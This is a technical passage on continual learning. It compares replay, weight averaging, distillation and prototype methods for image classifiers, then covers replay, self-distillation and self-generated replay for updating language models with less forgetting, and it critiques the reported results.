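Lower accuracy on new classes with a larger memory is weak evidence of lost plasticity. With a small memory, the network is biased toward predicting the newest classes, which raises its accuracy on them. A larger memory removes this bias, so accuracy on new classes would drop even if the network learned just as well as before.

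The comparison with a new network is more convincing. When the memory held all the old data, a network that continued from its old weights reduced its training loss more slowly than one that started afresh at each step. The researchers also compared accuracy. In the first row of this table, a new network trains at every step on the stored pictures and the new ones:

| | 20 per class | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
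|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network at each step | 46.2 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 66.1 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Replay with resetting and averaging | 52.2 | 67.3 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 77.7 |

With up to 200 stored pictures per class, starting from the old weights scores one or two points higher than training a new network, because the weights contain knowledge that the stored pictures lack. With 300 or more, it scores about three points lower. The exact crossing point is uncertain, because a new network gains six points between 200 and 300 pictures while plain replay gains less than two, which is an odd difference.

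#### Resetting and averaging weights

The last row shows the paper's remedy, Weight Space Consolidation. In each step after the first:

1. Keep a copy of the weights, and train normally for the first quarter of the passes.
2. Score every weight by |m| · v, where m is a running average of its gradient and v is a running average of its squared gradient. A high score means that the weight has received strong gradients in a consistent direction.
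3. Leave the top 20% of weights alone, and move each of the others halfway back to its value at the start of the step.
4. Continue training. At regular intervals, add the current weights to a running average, and use that average as the final network.

For example, if a low-scoring weight has moved from 0.2 to 0.6, the method pulls it back to 0.4. The method takes about as long as plain replay and needs room for a second set of weights. It gains 2.9 points over plain replay at 200 pictures per class and 2.0 at 400.

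Most of that gain probably comes from averaging. In a separate set of runs with 200 pictures per class, the full method scored 73.6%, averaging alone 72.3%, plain replay 71.6% and resetting alone 70.8%, so resetting doesn't seem to help unless averaging follows it. This result fits poorly with the idea that resetting restores plasticity. Moving weights back towards their old values should, if anything, make the network more like the old one. The full method scored almost a point lower in these runs than in the main comparison, so differences of a point are uncertain.

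Weight averaging is the part worth trying first because it is simple and takes little compute. If at least 60% of the old data is stored, training a new network works at least as well as the complete remedy.

### A fixed computing budget

Prabhu and colleagues limited computation instead of memory, which is the usual restriction. Their system could store every old picture but make only a fixed number of gradient updates in each step. They started with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1000 and added another 1,000 ImageNet classes in 20 steps. Each step allowed 400 updates on batches of 1,500 pictures, for a total of 600,000 pictures per step. By the fifth step the system had stored 1.5 million pictures, so training could cover only 40% of them. By the last step it could cover 25%.

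They also ran a test in which the same ImageNet pictures arrived in random order, and another with 580,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks in order of upload date. The landmark test allowed only 100 updates per step. For each test, the table compares plain replay, using equal numbers of pictures per class, with the same method plus distillation:

| Test | Plain replay | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
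| ImageNet, new classes in groups | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet, random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| Landmarks, by upload date | 35.7 | 26.4 |

Distillation has to run every picture through the teacher as well as the student, so Prabhu and colleagues gave it only two thirds as many updates. By their own estimate, computing a network's outputs takes a third of the work of a full update, so distillation should have had three quarters as many (300 instead of 267 on ImageNet). The extra updates might close the one-point gaps on ImageNet, but the nine-point gap on landmarks is probably too large for them to close.

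A larger training budget narrowed the gap between distillation and plain replay on the landmarks. Distillation finished 11.4 points behind with 40 updates per step and 3.9 points behind with 400, which is enough for about one full pass even in the last step. Storing the old outputs with each picture, as Dark Experience Replay does, would avoid the computation needed to run the teacher.

Other additions did no better. Elaborate rules for choosing which stored pictures to replay used half the budget on choosing and did worse than random selection. Bias Correction came close to plain replay, and Weight Aligning did worse. Neither result is surprising, because batches with equal numbers of pictures per class leave little imbalance for these two methods to correct.

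One reference network, trained only after all the data had arrived, beat the continual methods in the random-order ImageNet test. Its single training run used the combined budget of all the steps. A team that needs a new version only once a year may therefore get a better classifier for the same money by waiting than by updating every month. To match that network's accuracy after each of the 20 steps, the team would have to repeat the longer run each time, which would take 10.5 times as much computing in total.

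### When a large memory isn't an option

Even if storage is cheap, a team may not be allowed to keep the data. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and a company's own rules may require it to delete pictures after a few months.

Prabhu and colleagues answer that a small memory doesn't satisfy such duties either. If the rule is to delete a person's pictures, keeping 20 of them for a learning algorithm breaks the rule. They add that a trained network retains information about its training pictures, so deleting the pictures doesn't necessarily remove that information.

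*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the network as its own memory. Ordinary training tends to push a network towards the widest possible margin between classes, and the weights of such a network contain enough information to reconstruct some of its training data. The method replays these reconstructions along with the new data, and the paper reports large gains on three image collections and on factory data. But because some training data can be recovered from the weights, deleting a customer's stored records may not be enough to make the network forget that customer.

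Replay and distillation both make it harder to remove the influence of deleted pictures, because each new network builds on one that learned from them. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data avoids this problem, so a team that expects many deletion requests has a reason to retrain even where replay would be equally accurate and need less computation.

Ownership can be as much of an obstacle as privacy. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) deals with factories that don't share their production records. Its test data come from 270 welding cycles with 252 measurements each. These would fit in about 0.3 MB, so space isn't a problem, but a new site still can't train on the other sites' records.

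Small devices have limited storage and computing power. According to *Hypnos* (2026), which presents a continual-learning system for them, replay is the most robust and scalable approach, but it needs extra computation for each replayed example and a memory that grows with the number of classes.

#### A case from manufacturing

Sensors can also produce too much data to keep. As a rough illustration, a vibration sensor that takes 50,000 two-byte readings a second produces 8.6 GB a day. A hundred of them would produce almost 1,600 TB in five years, and at $25 per terabyte per month, storage would then cost $39,000 a month. Keeping 1% of the data would cost about $390 a month.

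Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a case at Bosch, which needs to predict when machines will require maintenance. Bosch introduced new product configurations while still producing the earlier ones, and the data cover 25 configurations over five years. A model must learn each new configuration without getting worse at the others, and storing all the sensor data for repeated retraining is often infeasible at this scale.

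The study's baselines included plain fine-tuning, methods that adapt a model to new conditions, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better than the baselines and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%. This is good evidence that forgetting costs money in a real factory. It doesn't show how continual learning would compare with retraining on five years of complete data, which the volume of data rules out.

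The Bosch problem is also domain-incremental, so the result says little about which method would suit a classifier that keeps gaining classes.

### Starting from a pre-trained network

All the CIFAR-100 results in the tables above come from networks that started with random weights. A pre-trained network already has useful features, so it can learn new classes while changing very little.

#### Prototypes on frozen features

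The simplest design freezes the whole feature extractor and stores only a prototype, or mean feature vector, for each class. It assigns a new picture to the class whose prototype is most similar to the picture's features by cosine. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions SimpleCIL as a baseline of this type.

Suppose the cat prototype is (1, 0) and the dog prototype is (0.6, 0.8). A picture with features (2, 2) has a cosine of 0.71 with cat and 0.99 with dog, so the answer is "dog". If we then add a horse prototype of (−0.6, 0.8), its cosine with the same picture is 0.14, so the answer is still "dog".

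iCaRL uses nearly the same rule, but its features move at every step, so it needs exemplars to recompute the means. With frozen features, the old prototypes stay correct and the system can delete the pictures. Adding a class takes one pass through its pictures and no gradient updates. With 768 features, a common size, each prototype takes 3 KB. The result is also the same whatever order the classes arrive in, so the final accuracy doesn't depend on the number of steps.

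Freezing the pre-trained network keeps its features from being forgotten, but also from improving. If those features don't separate two new classes, more data won't make the classes' prototypes useful for telling them apart.

#### Prompts and adapters

Prompts and adapters let a pre-trained network learn a limited amount with most of its weights frozen. Many of these methods use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly combines information from all the tokens. One extra token collects the information for classification.

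A prompt is a set of extra tokens whose values the network learns. They pass through the frozen layers with the picture's tokens and change what those layers compute. DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt both use prompts, and CODA-Prompt builds a different prompt for each picture by mixing learned components.

An adapter is a small trainable module attached to the frozen network. One popular form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W:

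W + B · A

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 12,288 weights, about 2% as many.

The position of an adapter affects how many weights it adds. *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training* leaves the pre-trained network intact and, for each step, puts a new small module between the network's classification token and the classifier. The paper reports leading accuracy with an eighth as many added weights as earlier methods.

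#### Features still move

Prompts and adapters reduce forgetting, but they bring back the problem of outdated prototypes. Yi and colleagues measured this by tracking the features of the first group of classes through later steps. They used the Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of points after shifting, rotating and scaling one to match the other as closely as possible. A distance of zero means the shape has not changed.

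On CIFAR-100, the distance exceeded 0.1 by the second step and rose to between 0.35 and 0.40. Yi and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as a change that simple movements can't explain. The features of a class may start as a compact cloud and end up as a crescent, with their mean outside it. A change of shape makes a single prototype a less reliable summary of the class, though it doesn't prove a loss of accuracy.

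Yi and colleagues therefore represent each class by its overall mean and several local ones. The score for a class is

α · cos(features, overall mean) + (1 − α) · cos(features, closest local mean)

where α balances the two. They also update the local means by running one stored picture for each of them through the network after every step and measuring how far its features have moved. They report consistent improvements when they used their classifier in seven existing methods. But the updating requires exemplars, which removes one of the main attractions of prototypes for a team that has to delete its pictures.

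### Whether the test classes are really new

High scores from pre-trained networks can be misleading, because the network may have learned the test classes before the test began. Many of these networks were trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures in some 21,000 classes, including many of the animals, plants and vehicles in CIFAR-100. A network that learned to tell cats from horses during pre-training has already seen them together, so it avoids the main difficulty of class-incremental learning when the test introduces horses in the fifth step.

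Such overlap is useful to someone building a product if the product's own classes are equally familiar to the network, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know how well a method will learn new things.

The usual harder tests only partly avoid overlap with the pre-training data. ImageNet-R shows 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, cartoons and toys, so it changes only the style of the pictures. CUB-200 requires finer distinctions between birds, but ImageNet-21K also contains many bird species. The ImageNet test of Prabhu and colleagues has less overlap, because its network had trained on 1,000 classes and then received 1,000 different ones.

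Their landmark test is the best evidence here on unfamiliar tasks. They compared training the whole network with training only the last layer, which is close to using frozen features. The last layer got three times as many updates because each one takes much less compute. Even so, with ImageNet-1000 pre-training, training only the last layer scored 23.7 points lower than training the whole network. Features that distinguish dogs from cars were evidently a poor basis for recognising thousands of individual buildings and places.

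Prabhu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a network that had also trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the gap fell to 9.5 points. Training only the last layer of this stronger network beat training all of the weaker one by 8.1 points, averaged over the steps. A better starting network can therefore help more than a better way of updating it. But Instagram users photograph many landmarks, so some of this improvement may again come from overlap with the pre-training data.

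These results come from a ResNet-50 with a trained last layer, not from a vision transformer with prototypes, and newer pre-trained networks may do better. RanPAC's collapse in one of Cha and Cho's tests is another reason for caution.

### Choosing a starting point

A quick way to test whether a pre-trained network suits a set of pictures is to compute prototypes for all the current classes, measure their accuracy on held-out pictures, and compare it with the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training on all those classes together. If the gap is a point or two, frozen features are probably enough. A gap like the one on landmarks means the features have to change, and the system then needs old data or some other protection against forgetting. The test should use the least familiar classes available, since future classes may be stranger than the present ones.

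The table is for classifiers that gain new classes. "Suitable" means that the pre-trained network did well in this experiment.

| Old data available | Computing for each update | Suitable pre-trained network | Try first | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Enough for a full training run | Yes or no | Retraining on everything, from pre-trained weights if they help | Plain replay from the current weights |
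| Nearly all | Less than one pass through the data | Yes or no | Plain replay with equal numbers of pictures per class | Waiting and retraining less often |
| A fifth to a half | Moderate | No | Plain replay with weight averaging | Weight Aligning, or a new network trained on the same pictures |
| About 20 pictures per class | Moderate | No | Replay with Weight Aligning | FOSTER or Dynamically Expandable Representation, if their extra cost is acceptable |
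| Few or none | Very small | Yes | Prototypes on frozen features | A trained last layer, if some pictures remain |
| Few or none | Moderate | Partly | Adapters or prompts | Prototypes on frozen features |
| None | Moderate | No | A feature extractor frozen after a large and varied first group | Distillation or an exemplar-free method trained from scratch |

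## Updating language models with replay and distillation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers fix the list of tokens before training, so learning French or a new programming language adds no outputs to the last layer. The corrections for new-class bias described earlier therefore do not directly apply. The prompt also usually shows which task the user wants, so updating a language model is closer to task-incremental or domain-incremental learning than to class-incremental learning.

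Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous collection of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of prompts and answers. People who download a finished model usually get the weights but not the pre-training text, so they can't replay it. Forgetting is also harder to measure than in a classifier, which has a list of old classes to test. In a language model, forgetting shows up as lower scores on skills the model had before, and nobody can test all of them.

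### Measuring forgetting without classes

The most direct way to measure forgetting is to run the same tests before and after an update. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used six tests unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, following instructions and programming, and counted any drop in score as forgetting. They also trained dozens of models with different settings and compared methods at equal accuracy on the new task.

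Another way to test for forgetting is to train a model on a sequence of tasks, then retest it on the earlier ones at the end. TRACE, a widely used sequence, has eight tasks, including classifying opinions in Chinese, summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 training examples per task. They reported the average final score and backward transfer, which is the average change in a task's score between learning it and finishing the sequence. The tasks use different scoring rules, so a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on another.

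For pre-training, researchers usually measure forgetting by the cross-entropy loss on held-out text similar to the old training data. A rise in this loss means the model predicts such text less well.

A low score may also mean that the model still has a skill but no longer uses it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.4% on the second TRACE task after plain fine-tuning on all eight. That task has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. A model that had only forgotten the subject would probably score at least that, which suggests that some of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were in the wrong format. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues on such "spurious forgetting", in which ten examples were enough to restore the expected format.

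A brief retraining test can therefore check whether a language model has kept a skill, roughly as a linear probe does for an image classifier. The tester trains the updated model on a few old examples and measures how much of its score returns. The tester should also train a copy saved before the model learned the skill on the same examples, because they might be enough to teach the skill from scratch. If the updated model then scores much higher than the copy, it had probably kept the skill.

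In *When Less is More*, Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on language understanding and then on mathematics. Replaying 0.1% of the earlier data raised accuracy on language understanding from 45% to 65%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model these skills, so replay probably just kept the skills in use. The results come from single runs.

### Mixing old text into continued pre-training

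A developer who still has the old text can mix some of it into every batch of new text. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 99 million, 560 million, 1.1 billion and 5.7 billion parameters (weights). Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of English, then 100 billion each of French and German. Old text made up 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch.

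If α is the share of old text in the training data, each new token requires training on 1/(1 − α) tokens in total. A 25% share therefore requires 1.33 times as much computation as no replay, and a 50% share requires twice as much. This is the same plain replay used for images, except that computation is the scarce resource. The old text was stored on disk with no size limit, so there was no need to choose exemplars.

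The table gives the loss on English text, first right after the English stage and then after German:

| Parameters | No replay | 25% old text | 50% old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.60, then 4.70 | 3.20, then 4.03 | 3.00, then 3.60 |
| 560 million | 3.30, then 4.20 | 2.90, then 3.53 | 2.55, then 3.12 |
| 1.1 billion | 3.00, then 3.70 | 2.50, then 2.78 | 2.30, then 2.50 |
| 5.7 billion | 1.90, then 2.00 | 1.20, then 1.30 | 1.10, then 1.17 |

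Replay reduces forgetting in the three smaller models. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, the loss on English rises by 0.70 without replay and by 0.28 with 25% old text. But the models with replay were already better at English before training on French began. The published algorithm replays stored text from the start, so these models probably trained on much of the English text more than once. In the largest model, the loss rises by 0.10 both without replay and with 25% old text, so nearly all of replay's advantage there comes from the extra training on English rather than from less forgetting.

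This matters for the study's main conclusion, that replaying a small share of old text is a better use of computation than a larger model, while replaying a large share is a worse one. Abbes and colleagues based this conclusion on curves fitted to the losses of the four model sizes. With equal training computation, the 560-million-parameter model with 50% old text finished with a lower average loss over the three languages than the 1.1-billion-parameter model without replay (2.29 against 2.50). The smaller model also takes less computation to run after training. Longer training on English would probably have produced some of the reduction in loss even if no other language had followed.

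They also combined replay with a method called Reptile, which makes a correction every 500 batches:

new weights = old weights + 0.1 · (current weights − old weights)

The correction moves each weight most of the way back to its value from 500 batches earlier. If a weight has moved from 0.20 to 0.60 in that time, the correction sets it to 0.24, keeping a tenth of the change. In theory, repeating this favours weights for which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions, so that learning from one batch also helps with the others. A-GEM has a similar aim but only removes conflicts between old and new gradients as they occur.

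With 25% old text, Reptile lowered the final average loss from 2.29 to 2.18 in the 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 1.08 to 0.91 in the largest model, with almost no extra computation. The models learn new languages surprisingly well, given that the formula discards nine tenths of each movement. The correction resembles the weight averaging that *Forget Forgetting* tested on both image classifiers and language models. Replay with Reptile still worked well when Abbes and colleagues added Arabic and Japanese to the sequence for the 1.1-billion-parameter model.

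### Why training on a model's own answers may help

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to reproduce answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training is "on-policy" when the answers come from the current version of the model.

An image of a dog has one correct label, but a question can have many good answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly and briefly 60% of the time, correctly and at length 20% of the time, and wrongly 20% of the time. Fine-tuning on correct long answers from another source could produce a model that always gives the long answer. Training that only removes the wrong answers would produce a model that gives the short answer 75% of the time and the long one 25% of the time. Both new models would always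 be right, but the second would have changed much less from the original.

The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that two models give to each answer, here the new model and the old one. The result is 1.61 for the model that always answers at length and 0.22 for the other. A smaller change on the new task should disturb other skills less, because the same weights serve both.

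The experiments in *RL's Razor* support this. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on the old tests barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with fine-tuning on outside answers. A robot-control model showed the same difference. The reinforcement learning had no explicit penalty for moving away from the old model.

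The KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicted forgetting, whereas weight changes didn't predict it consistently. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image network. Calculating the divergence requires no old data, so a developer can monitor it during training.

The image experiment also helps identify what causes forgetting. The network had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and it could answer with any digit of the same parity. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least and fine-tuned it on those. It forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, so a network can stay close to the old model without training on its own answers.

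*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on answers generated once by the initial model still caused severe forgetting, while generating new answers at the start of every pass through the data reduced it. This doesn't fit easily with the argument above, which implies that the initial model's own correct answers should require very little change. One possible explanation is that repeated training on a fixed set makes the model memorise those answers, which moves it away from the old mix.

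The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the direction of the KL divergence. Ordinary fine-tuning draws its examples from the target answers and makes the model more likely to give each one, whereas reinforcement learning draws examples from the model's own output and adjusts how likely they are.

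### A teacher that has seen the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use example answers instead. For each prompt, their method works like this:

1. The student, which is the model in training, answers the prompt.
2. The teacher is a copy of the same model, with a running average of the student's weights. It receives the prompt and an expert's answer.
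3. At every token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems from the prompt alone and 100% when the prompt also included the expert's answer. The model with the answer in its prompt served as the teacher. The researchers read 50 of its responses and found valid reasoning in all of them, so it wasn't simply copying. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the expert answers. In a sequence of three skills, a student trained from the teacher kept each skill as it learned the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost the earlier skills.

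In self-distillation the teacher supplies the new skill, whereas in Learning without Forgetting it protects the old classes. The student keeps its old skills because the teacher stays close to the model it came from. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that training the student to match this teacher fully favours plasticity, and proposes limiting how far the student moves towards it. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds that, in theory, self-distillation differs little from ordinary fine-tuning on a single task, so it is mainly useful for a sequence of updates.

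### On-Policy Replay

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to the replay memory and leave the loss function alone. After each task:

1. The current model answers prompts from the earlier tasks, once each.
2. A scorer ranks the answers, using either the task's own scoring rule or the model's confidence (the average log-probability of the tokens).
3. The best answers go into the memory, with equal numbers for each old task.
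4. The model trains on the next task's data and the memory together, with ordinary cross-entropy.

They tested this on TRACE with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a memory budget of 1%, averaging over three runs. The mean scores below are averages of the eight task scores in the paper:

| Method | Backward transfer: Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 | Mean score: Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
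|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −13.9 | −10.9 | −17.1 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 50.8 |
| Plain replay | −4.3 | −3.4 | −5.4 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 58.3 |
| Self-distillation | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.3 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 54.2 |
| On-Policy Replay, task's scoring rule | −2.3 | −2.0 | −2.9 | 66.1 | 68.0 | 59.3 |
| On-Policy Replay, confidence | −2.1 | −1.8 | −2.7 | 65.1 | 67.7 | 59.1 |

On-Policy Replay causes a little over half as much forgetting as plain replay. The gain in final scores is less certain, because the paper's overall figures don't always match its task scores. For Qwen2.5, the overall figures are 62.6 for plain replay and 65.5 for On-Policy Replay with the task's scoring rule, a lead of 2.9 points, but the task scores give a lead of only 0.6. For Llama 3.1, the lead is 3.6 points by the overall figures and 0.9 by the task scores.

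With a 10% budget, On-Policy Replay no longer had an advantage in final score, finishing at 65.9 against 66.1 for plain replay. Replaying the model's own answers still gave better backward transfer (−0.7 against −1.4).

When the researchers filled the memory with the lowest-scoring answers instead of the highest, backward transfer fell to −3.5, worse than with plain replay. The model had generated these answers too, so the filter matters at least as much as the answers' source. This result is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which describes the experiment as evidence that the source is what matters.

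Self-distillation has the best backward transfer in the table, partly because it learned some tasks badly. On meeting summaries, Qwen2.5 ended at 27.8 with self-distillation and 59.7 with plain replay. The test may also be unfair to the original method, in which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues train only on the student's own answers. Chen and colleagues describe their version as ordinary fine-tuning with an added penalty for departing from a teacher.

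Like iCaRL, On-Policy Replay trains on the old network's outputs for old examples, but it filters out many of the network's mistakes. Only the version that uses the task's scoring rule filters them out reliably, and it needs the correct answers. The version that filters by confidence needs only the old prompts, but it did worse on one of the arithmetic tasks, where the model was often confident and wrong.

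### When to replay

The methods described so far mix old and new examples throughout training. Two methods from 2026, inspired by research on how people forget, instead replay old examples at widening intervals.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, schedule replay by how far the weights have moved. The distance covered in the first 24 updates of a task counts as one "day", and replay takes place after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. If the weights move a total distance of 0.5 in the first 24 updates, the first four replays come at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5. Updates usually get smaller as training goes on, so the later replays are many more updates apart. During replay, a penalty also pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task, and it gets stronger when the weights are changing quickly.

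On a sequence of 15 text-generation tasks, with 2% of each task's data kept for replay, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.1% with FOREVER and 34.7% with replay at fixed intervals. Training on all the tasks together gave 48.2%.

The schedule accounts for only part of that gain. In tests with a single task order, the full method scored 42.5%, compared with 40.1% when the intervals were fixed and 39.9% when the intervals widened but the penalty was removed. Replaying only after each task had finished gave 40.9%, which suggests that much of the forgetting during a task is easy to reverse.

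*MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) also widens the intervals, but estimates a memory strength for every stored example. The strength decays over time, faster if the model's loss on the example is high, and returns to 1 when the example is replayed. Examples with low strength are more likely to be replayed next. After models were trained on three datasets in sequence, their average score on three tests was 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with fixed intervals, depending on the model. Training took 3% to 5% longer.

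The scores are more reliable than the paper's forgetting figures, which conflict. One table lists no forgetting for fixed intervals and 4.5 points for widening intervals, while another lists 4.8 and 2.4 points, respectively.

Replay at widening intervals would probably work less well for a class-incremental image classifier, because training on new images would lower the outputs for old classes throughout each gap. Language tasks with clearly different prompts don't compete so directly.

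### Replay without the old data

Robins's pseudopatterns used random inputs because the network couldn't produce realistic ones, but a language model can because it is trained to generate text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) freeze a copy of the model before the update and generate text from it, prompting it with only the marker that begins a text. They use this text as replay data. Unlike generative replay for images, this method doesn't need a second network to generate the data.

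The training loss is

loss on the new data + λ · loss on the replayed text

where λ sets the strength of the protection. The second loss can be ordinary next-token prediction or the KL divergence between the frozen copy's probabilities and the new model's. The KL version is a form of distillation, similar to Dark Experience Replay. On text that the model wrote itself, both versions have the same gradient on average, but the KL version is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all possible tokens and not just the one in the text.

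In a small test, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, one after the other. It lost each skill under ordinary training and kept all of them with self-generated replay.

The most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given only the starting marker, it still wrote texts like those in its pre-training data, including a medical trial report and Python code. Marek and colleagues then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With the KL loss, the model kept almost all its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another model's public training data worked equally well.

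With the next-token loss, however, replaying that public text caused more forgetting than no replay. This is probably because the model had to learn an unfamiliar collection of text as well as Verilog, whereas the KL loss only trains it to keep its old predictions. For a developer without the original data, the KL loss with substitute text is therefore the better choice.

A model writing freely may rarely produce text about a specialised skill. In *Self-Evolving Pseudo-Rehearsal for Catastrophic Forgetting with Task Similarity in LLMs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues create varied prompts for particular tasks by using templates and masking parts of the text. The target answers blend the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models. The researchers report over two points less forgetting than earlier methods that use artificial examples.

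In *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning*, Xia, Tong and colleagues present ALER, a method that searches for the inputs on which the model has changed most. It adjusts the vectors that represent a prompt inside the model until the new model's logits differ as much as possible from those of the frozen old one, then distils from the old model on these inputs. The researchers report a better balance between old and new skills on two fine-tuning datasets and six general tests.

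ALER chooses the inputs it distils on, whereas Learning without Forgetting uses whatever new pictures arrive. This should help preserve skills that the new data doesn't cover. But the inputs ALER finds are lists of numbers that needn't correspond to any real text, so some of the effort may go into disagreements that no user would encounter.

### The limit set by capacity

A language model doesn't always have room for new material, unlike the image classifiers described at the start, which had room for both old and new classes. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters can store only about 1.5 to 3 MB.

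They pre-trained two models of this size on mostly English text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the KL loss on self-generated text. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Changing λ only changed how much it gained in one language and lost in the other. In related tests, strong protection kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target loss on Spanish.

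The heavily trained model also started with better English, so it had more to lose. To allow for this, the researchers compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pre-training loss. The larger ones forgot less, as one would expect if spare capacity matters, but replay made more difference than size.

These findings are relevant to small models that developers train for a long time to make them cheap to run, some on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. But nearly all the experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters and a single new task, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from size and loss instead of measuring it. The experiments therefore don't show when a model with billions of parameters would run out of spare capacity.

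If a model does have room for new material, choosing a learning rate means weighing forgetting against training time. A lower rate reduces forgetting, but only up to a point. Below that point, cutting the rate to a tenth means ten times as many updates to learn the same material, with no further benefit. In tests with English and Spanish, replay allowed a high rate, so training finished sooner with little forgetting.
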